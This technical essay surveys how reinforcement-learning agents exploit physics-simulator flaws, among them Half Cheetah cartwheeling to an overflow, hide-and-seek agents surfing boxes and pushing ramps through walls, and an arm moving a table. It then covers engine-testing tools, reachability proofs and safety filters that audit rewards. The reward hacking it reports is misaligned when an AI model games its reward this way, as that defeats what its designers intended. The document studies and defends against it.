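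Numbers stored in a computer also have a largest possible value. A 16-bit counter, for example, can count up to 65,535, and adding 1 takes it back to 0. This kind of rollover explains Robert Feldt's evolved aircraft controller, which got a perfect score because the simulator recorded an enormous braking force as zero. According to Lehman and colleagues, near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected the problem to be difficult and found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator.

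A more recent overflow involved Half Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner rewarded mostly for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned a learning algorithm's settings. The runner was expected to learn to move right, then walk, then run. Some agents instead learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running, and some went so fast that the simulator stopped with an overflow error.

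Agents that ran normally typically scored around 10,000 in a 1,000-step episode, or about 10 per step. The five best agents in the most successful search averaged around 50,000, which corresponds to roughly 50 m/s. Zhang and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a bug that lets forward speed grow towards infinity. They stopped plotting a group's results once the error had ended training for a third of its agents.

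The lack of a finite bound on Half Cheetah's reward would have pointed to a real problem in this simulator, but an engineer might have dismissed it as a false alarm because a legged robot can only run so fast. It also would not have revealed the cartwheels or shown how an agent could reach unrealistic speeds.

### Forces, furniture and episode endings

Some impossible-looking behaviour comes from a deliberate simplification by the designers. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), seekers had to find hiders, who could build shelters from boxes and walls. Each agent moved by applying a force directly to itself, whether or not it was on the ground. This saved the designers from simulating legs, and on flat ground it looked like ordinary movement.

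Dharna and colleagues recount that the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. In the simulator, the force on an agent had no matching force on anything else, so an agent that gripped the box while standing on it moved the box along with itself. A real person can't do this just by holding on and pushing forward, because whatever pushes the person forward also pushes the box back.

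The hiders also exploited how MuJoCo handles contact. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the play area, where the seekers could no longer use it. *Specification Gaming Examples* adds that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The agents were rewarded for hiding or for finding the hiders, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, so the scores alone would not have revealed these tricks.

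Leaving out a constraint can have the same effect even when the engine works correctly. The robot arm that moved a table instead of sliding a block across it was performing a task from FetchPush, an environment in OpenAI's Gym library. The designers presumably pictured a table that was heavy or bolted down, as a real robot's would be. The simulated table could move, and pushing it brought the block to the target. An engineer who checked only the engine's laws of motion would find no error, because a light table does slide when pushed.

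Designers can also block an action without blocking its result. In an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues (2015), the researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. Commands could no longer open the gripper, but other forces could. A condition such as "the gripper stays closed" therefore holds only if nothing else in the simulation can force the gripper open.

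The rules for ending an episode also restrict which states an agent can reach. Many walking tasks stop as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because the agent doesn't spend the rest of the episode thrashing on the ground. Stopping early also excludes every state that the robot could reach only after falling. In the formula for the reachable set, no action leads out of a state that ends the episode.

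Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule for a simulated humanoid. They were looking for many different ways to move, sorted by the share of time each foot touched the ground. In one, the robot fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, and its feet almost never touched the ground. The researchers had thought a value of zero for both feet was impossible, because a walking robot needs to use its feet.

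The physics need not be faulty for this to happen. The original rule for ending an episode had kept this way of moving from appearing. Engineers should therefore treat such a rule as part of the environment when they argue that a state is unreachable, and repeat the argument if the rule changes. For example, reward code that penalised foot contact to encourage light steps might be harmless with the height limit in place but reward crawling without it.

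### Simulators that a network has learned

Some researchers replace the hand-written engine with a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this for the video game Doom. They trained one network to compress each frame and a second to predict how the compressed frames would change. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, in a task where monsters shoot fireballs at the player.

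The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Policies that exploit the learned model's errors look good under that model but fail in the real game, usually because they visit states unlike those in the training data.

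*Specification Gaming Examples* also records a broader problem that Mishra and colleagues described in 2017. Planning algorithms that use a learned model tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment the model predicts worst.

Selection alone can cause this, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each earn 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2 points on average, because the planner picks the plan that the model overestimates most, but that plan will still earn 10. Comparing more plans increases the expected error for the chosen plan, so a stronger search needs a more accurate model.

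With a hand-written engine, however, the agent really does receive the extra reward if the engine's errors are part of the environment in which it trains and is scored. Half Cheetah's cartwheels scored well in the simulator itself, and would be a problem only for someone who wanted to build the robot.

### Why random tests miss what an optimiser finds

An engineer who runs the simulator with random actions will probably miss these states. Suppose the sliding block needs 200 pushes to the left in a row to hit the left wall at full speed. A policy that chose left or right at random would make all 200 pushes about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The block would spend most of its time moving slowly near the middle of the track, where the simulator works well.

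Suppose an agent trains on reward code that rewards speed in either direction. Pushing steadily in one direction gets more reward than pushing randomly, so the agent learns to do that long before it encounters any bug. It then hits a wall at full speed in most episodes. Small differences in its position at impact lead to rebounds of 15, 25 or 45 m/s, and faster rebounds get more reward. The agent can learn which approach to the wall gets the most reward without any information that the wall is faulty.

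Evolution could also improve the exploit used by Sims's creatures little by little, because a slightly faster twitch produced slightly more energy. A glitch is harder to find when the agent gets no extra reward until it has everything right.

An optimiser can also miss an exploit if performance has to drop before the exploit can be found. Half Cheetah agents usually had to fall over before they could learn to roll. In one variant of their search, Zhang and colleagues returned agents to an earlier version whenever performance dropped sharply. When they tuned the planning settings with this variant, the agents learned to run well but not to roll. Other training methods did expose the bug in the same simulator, so a successful training run does not prove that the bug is absent.

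Optimisers can be useful testers for the same reason. Feldt's experience with the aircraft controller led him to propose using evolution to look for software bugs. Lehman and colleagues report that others later recognised this work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which uses such searches for engineering tasks.

### Testing physics engines for bugs

Xiao and colleagues built a tool for finding errors in physics engines and had to choose its starting states. When they set a robot arm's joint angles at random, more than 70 percent of the resulting states were plainly invalid, such as ones with the hand inside a hard surface. Google's Brax engine simulated such states without a warning. An error that followed would have been a false alarm, because the tester had created the impossible state.

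They therefore began with one state they had checked by hand, ran the simulator forward with varying forces, and used the states it passed through as test inputs. If the engine obeys the laws of physics, every state it reaches from a valid state is also valid, so an invalid state reached this way is evidence of a bug. The method tests only reachable states, though it covers a small sample of them.

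The tool, PhyFu, can also recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. It relies on the fact that, in a predictable system without friction, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces. PhyFu changes a starting state slightly, runs both versions, and adjusts the second starting state to try to make the final states match. If they match while the starting states are still clearly different, the simulated motion must be wrong. If the adjustment can't make them match, PhyFu reports an error in the gradients, the engine's calculations of how the final state depends on the starting state.

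The researchers tested four engines, Brax, Taichi, NVIDIA's Warp and Stanford's Nimble, in two scenarios each, with 10,000 inputs per scenario. They found 5,932 inputs that led to errors, or about 7 percent. Of these, 341 showed no obviously wrong pattern and may be false alarms. Many of the others concerned gradients, which matter only to training methods that use them. These figures count inputs rather than bugs. By the time of publication, the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs, and the developers had fixed two of them.

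Two of the bugs closely resemble the mechanisms behind known reward hacks. When several objects collided at the same moment, Nimble applied each collision's push twice, which doubled the change in velocity. A perfectly bouncy ball that should leave a wall at 1 m/s would leave at 3 m/s, with nine times the energy. Brax modelled contact only at the end of each step, even if objects would have touched earlier. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a small object moving at 5 m/s could pass through a wall 3 cm thick. According to Xiao and colleagues, a user had already complained that this flaw led to poor training results. The developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

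PhyFu found 13 to 195 percent more errors, depending on the engine and scenario, when it used earlier results to choose what to test next. It gave priority to states far from those that had caused no errors. The gain was largest for balls in Brax and Nimble, where some bugs appeared only when several objects collided at once. This search is much weaker than training an agent for millions of steps on a reward that the bug increases, so the difference between random testing and an optimiser is probably larger than these gains.

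The method requires a system without friction, so it can't be used for walking, gripping or pushing, the tasks in which agents have most often exploited contact. Comparing two engines on the same scene would avoid that restriction, but Xiao and colleagues rejected this because engines can give different results for legitimate reasons, such as different models of how a soft object deforms. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which engines gave different results for identical scenes and for recordings of real impacts.

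Simulation faults also cause many of the bugs in robot software. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) classified 885 bugs by cause and attributed 230 to simulation. Among the 657 bugs that concerned perception, interaction, control or simulation, the most common type was incomplete modelling of physical features, with 168. Inconsistent interactions between objects accounted for only 12. These counts suggest looking for reward hacks in what a simulator leaves out, such as a table's fixings, as well as in how it calculates collisions.

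Zhou and colleagues looked for errors during ordinary use of a simulator. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every step of an episode and flags any object that starts to move faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. For a falling object, it compares the speed with √(2gΔz), the speed a fall of height Δz would produce under gravity g. It can then replay the episode exactly except for one changed setting, to see whether the suspected error affected the outcome.

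| Benchmark | Engine | Episodes with an unexplained movement | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (one policy) | PhysX | 80 of 2,060 | 21.8 m/s |
| RoboDojo (one policy) | PhysX | 7 of 40 | 6.3 m/s |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | 2 of 400 | 1.57 m/s |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | 5 of 300 | 1.19 m/s |

These figures come from an automatic detector, and people still need to check its flags. In a larger set of RoboDojo episodes and on another benchmark, RoboLab, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real errors. The detector rarely missed real errors, though. Reviewers found only one among 200 unflagged episodes.

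With PhysX repaired to use the smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at the five container tasks, up from 89, and no object flew out. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The repair did not address a separate problem on RoboLab, where some objects stuck to a fully open gripper.

Both the vanishing ramps and the cartwheeling Half Cheetah occurred in MuJoCo, even though it looks much safer than PhysX in this comparison. The policies were not learning from their scores during the SimuGuard audit, so they encountered errors only by accident. A low rate of such accidents is good evidence that a benchmark's scores are roughly right for those policies, but weak evidence about what an agent would find if the same errors increased its reward. Ruling out such states altogether would require a proof about the engine's code.

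## Why is it so much harder to analyse the reward and the simulator together?

A proof about an engine's code has to cover every state the engine can produce, and there are usually far too many to check one at a time. Analysis tools therefore work with whole sets of states, computing the reachable set step by step from the allowed starting states. The exact set soon becomes complicated in shape, so the tool replaces it with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box with a minimum and a maximum for each quantity.

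### Following a box through the simulator

The tool needs a starting set, a step function that it can read, and a way to know when to stop. For the sliding block, let the motor command a be any number from −1 (full push to the left) to 1 (full push to the right), and let friction remove 1 percent of the velocity v in each step:

$$v' = 0.99\,v + 0.05\,a$$

The block starts at rest. After one step its velocity is between −0.05 and 0.05, and after two steps between −0.0995 and 0.0995. The tool only has to calculate the two ends of each range to cover every motor command in between. After 100 steps the range is ±3.17, and after 200 steps it is ±4.33. It keeps growing towards ±5 but never reaches it, so in exact arithmetic a tool that added one step at a time would never finish.

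The tool can stop once it finds a set of states that no step can leave. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) calls such a set an inductive invariant if it also contains every starting state and no unsafe state. Here the tool could guess a velocity range of ±5 and check it by calculating the largest possible next velocity, 0.99 × 5 + 0.05 = 5. The speed therefore stays at or below 5 for episodes of any length, whatever the agent does, as long as the block doesn't touch a wall.

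The stiff spring walls break this invariant, since a block that hits one at 5 m/s can leave at 45 m/s. A tool that analysed the wall's code would find that a step can take the velocity outside ±5 m/s. This would expose the glitch before any agent had trained in the simulator, which is the main attraction of closed-loop analysis.

But if the tool used boxes, it would report a top speed of 55 m/s instead of 45. Its box combines every depth from 0 to 5 cm with every velocity from −5 to 5 m/s, so it includes a block that is 5 cm deep and already moving outwards at 5 m/s, to which the wall adds 50 m/s. No block is ever in that state during its first collision. Without friction, the true top speed rises ninefold with each further collision, while the tool's figure rises elevenfold, to 605 and then 6,655 m/s. This is the same kind of false alarm as the robot foot that touched the ground from a metre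 up, and it occurs even though the tool now has the simulator's code.

### What no algorithm can decide

Simulators with contact combine smooth motion with sudden switches. The standard mathematical model for this is a *hybrid automaton*, which has a finite number of modes, a law of motion for each mode, and rules for switching between them. The block has one mode for sliding freely and one for each wall it can touch.

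Deciding whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is impossible in general, even for fairly simple automata. An algorithm can decide this for timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. But Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that no algorithm can do so in general if one of the clocks is a stopwatch, which the automaton can pause.

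They also found a fairly broad class for which the question stays decidable. In the longer journal version, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) illustrate the laws of motion in this class with a water tank. Depending on a valve, the water level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. The question stays decidable with such quantities if the automaton never compares two that follow different laws, and if it resets a quantity whenever its law changes. Real tanks don't meet the second condition, because turning the valve doesn't reset the water level. A bouncing object doesn't meet it either, because it keeps its position when it bounces.

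Simple motion in straight lines can be just as unpredictable. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli study a point that moves through a space divided into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Its velocity is constant within each region, so it changes direction only at the boundaries. In three dimensions, according to *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994), such a point can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No algorithm can therefore decide in every three-dimensional case whether the point will reach a given place, although there is an algorithm that can do so in two dimensions.

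Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a single particle moving in straight lines and bouncing off fixed walls on a flat table can imitate any Turing machine. The particle's exact position encodes the contents of the memory tape and the cell where the machine is working. Parabolic walls move the machine one cell along the tape, and finely rippled walls read or change the symbol there. The particle reaches a certain stretch of wall if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can always predict whether it gets there, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

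This table needs infinitely many ripples and exact positions. Once the machine has moved 11 cells to the right, the pieces of wall that the particle has to hit are only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ wide. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so an ordinary simulation of the table would fail after about a dozen memory cells.

Real simulators have finite memory, so an exhaustive search of their states is possible in principle. But a robot described by 18 numbers of 64 bits each has 2¹¹⁵² possible states (about 10³⁴⁷), which is too many to search in practice.

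Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability*, worked out how much of the difficulty remains under such limits. They studied maps that divide a space into flat-sided regions and use one linear formula per region to calculate the next point. These are their results for two or more dimensions:

| Limit | Can a point from the starting region reach the target region? |
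|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of steps | NP-complete |
| Every step rounds to a fixed precision | PSPACE-complete |

If a problem is *NP-complete*, nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case, although a successful run is easy to check once found. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard.

The proof for a fixed number of steps uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. The digits of the starting point encode which numbers to include. Each step reads one digit and adds the corresponding number if it is included, and the point lands in the target region only if the total equals the target. With 100 numbers there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. In a reward audit, the agent's actions could make the same choices one at a time, so a 100-step episode is long enough to contain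 a problem of this size.

A limit on time helps less than a limit on steps, because a model with continuous time can switch modes any number of times within a second. In *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata*, Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi (2014) proved that even with a time limit, reachability is undecidable for timed automata that can call one another like subroutines and have five or more clocks. Training simulators usually limit the number of steps, so they avoid this particular problem.

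Randomness doesn't make the question easier. For a simple class of random hybrid systems, *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that no algorithm can always estimate the probability of reaching a state with an error below one half. In the worst case, no algorithm is more accurate than always answering "50 percent", which is never off by more than one half.

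As with bounds on reward code, these theorems still allow cautious answers, and they don't show that any particular simulator is impossible to analyse. In practice, engineers are more likely to be limited by the time and memory needed for a calculation that is possible in theory.

### Contact modes and rotating boxes

A four-legged robot can have each foot on or off the ground, which gives 2⁴ = 16 contact modes at every step. Over 100 steps there are 16¹⁰⁰ sequences of modes, or about 3 × 10¹²⁰. Many of them are impossible, but a tool has to prove that before ignoring them.

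An inductive invariant is a set of states that no step can leave, so using one means the tool doesn't have to examine the sequences. It only has to check that no step leaves the set in any of the 16 modes, which takes 16 checks however long the episode lasts. The difficulty is finding a set that works for all 16. If a wall simply reversed the block's velocity, a velocity within ±5 would stay in that range after every collision, and the proof would take two lines. With the spring walls, no such range exists because the speed can keep growing.

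A tool that works forward step by step can limit the number of sets by merging them, but a merged set can include states that were in none of the originals. Suppose a ball may be approaching a wall at 5 m/s or may have just bounced off it at 5 m/s. A box that covers both possibilities also includes a ball that is standing still.

Boxes can grow even without contact. Take a square set of states that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions, and suppose each step of the simulator turns it by 45 degrees around its centre. The true set never changes size. However, an upright box around the turned square is wider by a factor of √2, about 1.41. The tool then turns this larger box, puts another box around it, and so on. After 20 steps the box is

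$$(\sqrt{2})^{20} = 1{,}024$$

times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown at all.

If the reward were the horizontal coordinate, the tool would report a possible reward of 1,024, but no reachable state would earn more than 1.41. Analysing the reward code and the simulator together can even give a looser bound than analysing the reward code alone. If the coordinate's declared range were −10 to 10, the reward code alone would give a bound of 10, and the box would exceed that at the seventh step.

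This can happen even when nothing in the simulation spins. The position and velocity of a weight bouncing on a spring trace a circle when plotted in suitable units, so a set of such states rotates once per bounce. Shorter time steps make the problem worse. Over a full rotation, eight steps of 45 degrees widen the box by a factor of 16. With 360 steps of 1 degree, each step widens it by only 1.7 percent, but together they widen it by a factor of about 480.

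Better tools use shapes that can turn and bend with the set, which removes the error entirely for a pure rotation. Contact is still hard for them to handle because some states in the set hit the wall during a step and others don't. The tool must then either split the shape or put a looser one around both groups.

### Reading a physics engine

The block's law of motion fits on one line when the block is away from the walls, but a physics engine's step function may run to many thousands of lines. Some of the most important parts of that function are also the hardest to analyse.

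When several objects touch at once, each contact force affects the others, so many engines start with a guess at the forces and improve it over many rounds. Suppose an episode has 1,000 actions, the engine takes five internal steps for each action, and the contact solver makes up to 50 rounds per step. The tool has to follow its set of states through as many as 250,000 rounds, and each round can make the set looser.

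Assuming that the solver finds the exact forces would make the analysis much easier, but the tool would then be analysing a more accurate simulator than the one in which the agent trains. In the block example, a real spring sends the block back at 5 m/s, but the simulator sends it back at 45 m/s. A tool that used the textbook equation for a spring would prove that the speed never exceeds 5 m/s and would miss the faster rebound.

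Computer arithmetic causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. With standard 64-bit numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, so the same state and action can lead to different next states. The differences are tiny at first, but repeated collisions can magnify them. The tool must allow for every possible order or add a margin for rounding.

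Some engines are available only as compiled programs, without source code. An engineer can run such an engine as often as necessary, but those runs test only the inputs the engineer chooses. Anderson and colleagues require a formula that gives, for every state and action, a set containing all possible next states. Somebody would have to write that formula for the engine and show that it is correct. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment as a current challenge in verifying reinforcement learning.

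### One policy or every policy

Much of the research on closed-loop analysis is about whether one trained policy can reach an unsafe state. That is an easier problem than a reward audit, which has to cover every policy that training might find.

If the policy always pushes the block fully to the right, then after 100 steps the block is in exactly one state, 1.86 metres to the right of the centre and moving at 3.17 m/s. If the agent can choose any command at every step, the block may be anywhere within 1.86 metres of the centre, with any velocity the motor could have given it on the way there. Even with only two possible commands, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of commands over the 100 steps.

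A well-trained policy can also make the reachable set smaller over time. In Cart Pole, a good policy brings the pole back towards upright from many angles, so the states move closer together. If the pushes are arbitrary, the pole can fall either way, and the set spreads out until the episode ends.

In one respect, though, an audit is simpler than verifying a trained policy. The tool needs only the range of allowed actions and doesn't have to analyse a neural network. Marzari and colleagues note that checking even a single decision of a network against all inputs in a set is NP-hard. An audit's result also holds for every future policy trained in the same simulator. A proof about one policy has to be redone after more training, and Anderson and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to verify neural networks repeatedly while they learn.

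An audit also has to deal with the reward itself. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper bound on the probability that a policy reaches a failure state within a fixed number of steps. They don't need to define any rewards, because the user says which states count as failures. For an audit, the engineer could store the total reward g as one more number in the state:

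$$g' = g + r$$

An "unsafe" state would then be one in which g is suspiciously high. But the tool may lose track of how g relates to the other quantities. Suppose a corrected version of the block's simulator keeps the speed at or below 5 and the block on its track. With a box, the upper bound on g would grow by 5 in every step and reach 5,000 after 1,000 steps, although the true total can't exceed 1,000 because the intermediate positions cancel.

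Bacci and Parker had the same difficulty when bounding the probability of failure. Simple ways of grouping states gave bounds that were too high to be useful, so they repeatedly split the groups in which the policy's behaviour varied too much.

An engineer could verify the finished policy after training. That would show whether this policy can trigger a known glitch, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on its score. But by then someone has already paid for the training, and even if this policy can't trigger the glitch, another run with a different random seed might produce one that can.

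Few tools analyse more than one step ahead, even for fixed policies. Marzari and colleagues compare more than a dozen tools and methods, only three of which are multi-step. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Marzari and colleagues also report that a representative reachability method becomes looser as the number of steps grows, and that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks.

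### What current tools can prove

The nearest thing to such a benchmark is an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse neural-network controllers together with the system they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, in which four tools worked on 12 tasks. Each task has a state of at most 12 numbers and covers between 0.4 and 40 seconds of motion. The networks have no more than 1,000 neurons, which is small even for a robot controller.

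The table shows six of the tasks. The times are how long each tool ran.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Motion covered | Proved by | Attempted without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from another car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools (0.1 to 3.2 s) | |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach (67 s), JuliaReach (825 s) | CORA |
| Avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach (135 s), CORA (412 s) | JuliaReach |
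| Flying a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA (33 s), CROWN-Reach (3,466 s) | JuliaReach |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA, from a smaller starting set (227 s) | CROWN-Reach |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | None | CORA, JuliaReach |

JuliaReach gave a clear false alarm on the quadrotor because its reachable set was too loose to show that the aircraft stays near its target height. Simulations suggested that it does, and the other two tools proved it. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers made the starting range 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. An engineer with only this tool would not have known whether the controller was faulty or the analysis too coarse.

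The docking task is still in that situation. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs look stable while CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". They attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which sets a speed limit that rises with distance instead of a fixed limit on one quantity. JuliaReach proved the property when the range of starting velocities was halved.

On the pole-balancing task, CORA succeeded only when each starting range was cut to 40 percent of its original width, which left about 2.6 percent of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues think this high frequency may be why the sets are so loose.

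Verification time depends heavily on the policy. For the obstacle task, the competition included a second controller for the same robot, trained to cope with uncertainty about the robot's state. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster than it verified the standard controller. People who verify policies can therefore train one that is easier to analyse, but an auditor doesn't have that choice.

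A small change to the model can reverse the result of the analysis. In the single-pendulum task, the controller is supposed to act every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it brings the pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, can analyse only controllers that react continuously. The controller fails under that assumption, and a simulated run confirms the failure. Both results may be right for their own model, so a proof about an idealised simulator is little evidence about the real one unless someone also shows that the two behave alike.

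Finding a violation was usually much quicker than proving that there is none, because one bad run is enough to show a violation. Three tools took between 2 and 7 seconds to show that the controller for a model airplane, also with 12 numbers in its state, breaks its safety rule. This is encouraging for engineers looking for exploits, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

Recent progress on these tasks has been in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools could solve essentially the same tasks as in 2025.

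None of the competition's 12 tasks includes collisions or objects that push against each other, so the results don't show whether reachability tools can analyse a robot that walks or grips. The tools can handle small contact problems such as a single bouncing ball, which is a standard introductory example of a hybrid automaton.

Half Cheetah would be a much larger problem than any of these tasks. Its state has 18 numbers, an episode of 1,000 steps covers 50 seconds, its feet keep hitting the ground, and an audit would have to allow every action at every step. The usual remedy for a loose set is to split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each separately. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and took almost an hour. Splitting each of Half Cheetah's 18 numbers into ten ranges would give 10¹⁸ boxes, which would take about 100 billion years to analyse at the same rate.

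## What can be done between checking the code alone and checking everything?

An engineer who can't analyse a whole physics engine can still use some facts about the environment. These facts might come from a check that runs during training, a simplified model, recorded episodes, or a search for suspicious states.

### Enforcing preconditions during training

Reward code can check its preconditions every time it runs. For the sliding block, the precondition is that no step is longer than 0.05 metres, which corresponds to a reward between −5 and 5. If a step is longer, the code can reject it and give no reward, clip the reward to the nearest allowed value, or end the episode.

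If the last line of the reward code returns min(r, 5), the reward can't exceed 5 in any simulator, and you can prove this without reading the physics engine. But the wall still throws the block back at 45 m/s, and the agent then earns 5, as much as for the best driving without the glitch. The cap also hides the glitch from anyone who watches for rewards above 5, so the code should record the reward before capping it.

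Some of these rules create a new exploit. With the original reward, any round trip earns a total of zero because the gains and losses cancel. A block that starts at rest at the left end can drive normally to the right end. The right wall then throws it back at about 45 m/s, and even with friction it returns to the left end about 60 steps later.

| Rule for a step longer than 0.05 metres | Reward for going right | Reward for the fast return | Total |
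|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Cap the reward at 5, with no lower limit | 2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Clip the reward to between −5 and 5 | 2,000 | about −300 | about 1,700 |
| Reject the step and give 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| End the episode | 2,000 | the return never happens | 2,000 |

An upper cap alone is safe here because it never raises a reward, so it can't raise the total. Clipping at both ends makes the penalty for the return trip much too small, and rejecting the fast steps removes it. An agent that learned to slow down again at the left wall could then repeat the trip for more reward. All four rules keep the reward for one step at or below 5, so checking that limit doesn't show which of them is safe.

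Ending the episode prevents the return trip but can create new incentives. Suppose the designer instead subtracts 1 point per step until the block reaches the right-hand end. A block that starts at rest 5 metres left of the centre needs about 400 steps to reach that end, but only about 185 to hit the left wall. If a fast rebound ends the episode, the agent loses about 185 points by crashing and about 400 by finishing, so it has a reason to crash. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an extra penalty of 1,000 points for ending the episode this way would remove that reason.

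When every step earns a reward, the agent instead has an incentive to keep the episode going. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, documents a "healthy reward" for its four-legged Ant robot. By default, the robot gets 1 point for every step in which its state stays within set limits. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would therefore earn 1,000 points.

These limits are declared preconditions that depend on the robot. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the Farama Foundation sets a minimum height of 0.7 and a maximum tilt of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Crossing either limit ends the episode by default. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the foundation's announcement, explains that users generally have to change the height range for a different robot, and gives 0.48 to 0.68 for one four-legged machine and 0.195 to 0.75 for a smaller one. It also reports a bug in earlier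 versions, which gave the healthy reward on every step, even when the robot was outside its healthy range.

A program can also check actions and prevent unsafe ones before the simulator takes a step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to do this. The program can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, change it to the nearest safe action, or let the agent choose only from safe actions.

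Such a filter could keep the block away from the faulty walls. At 5 m/s, the block needs about 1.5 metres to stop under full braking. The filter would brake whenever waiting another step might make it impossible to stop before the wall. The engineer could then prove that the block never touches a wall using only the one-line law for free sliding, without having to understand the wall's code. However, the agent could no longer reach the end of the track at full speed, which some tasks might require.

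Anderson and colleagues built a more general filter. It lets a neural network act only if every next state that a worst-case model allows is inside a proved invariant. Otherwise, a simpler, verified policy takes over. They update this policy and the invariant during training, because a fixed filter can restrict learning unnecessarily.

Krasowski and colleagues tested filters on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. All the filters kept the system safe, and replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Penalising the agent whenever the filter intervened improved training further.

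The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything relevant that the real system can do. An agent can defeat the filter wherever the model leaves something out. For example, if a glitch in the middle of the track also accelerated the block, a filter that assumed ordinary sliding there would allow the action that triggered the glitch.

### Joining the code to a simplified model

Control engineers call the physical system that a program controls the *plant*. *Integrating Physical Systems in the Static Analysis of Embedded Control Software* (Cousot, 2005) proposes turning the plant's equations into code and analysing that code together with the control program. The analyser Astrée had already proved that large flight-control programs have no run-time errors, almost regardless of what the aircraft does. But proving that the program keeps the aircraft stable requires a model of the aircraft.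 The four-page paper doesn't report results for any system.

*HybridFluctuat*, by Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, explains that without such a model, an analyser given only a sensor's range has to allow for the reading jumping instantly from its minimum to its maximum. This is the same false alarm as the block's jump from −10 to 10.

Their tool reads a control program written in C and differential equations for the plant. Whenever the program reads a sensor, the tool calculates a range that must contain the true value at that moment. Bouissou and colleagues tried it on three systems:

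- Two connected water tanks start with levels between 3 and 8 in one and between 4 and 7 in the other. The tool proved that the levels stay between 2.4 and 8.5 and between 3.5 and 7.8. It split the starting ranges into pieces 0.1 wide and took an hour.
- Several rooms share a limited number of heaters. With every room starting at 20 degrees and a 10 percent uncertainty in the system's parameters, the tool proved in 28 seconds that no room falls below 11.5 degrees.
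- A simplified part of the flight software for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo spacecraft, has about 400 lines of code and a plant described by seven numbers. The tool covered only the first 50 seconds from a single starting point. Over that time, the spacecraft moved towards its intended safe orientation.

The spacecraft result is encouraging evidence about the software, but it doesn't cover other starting points or later times.

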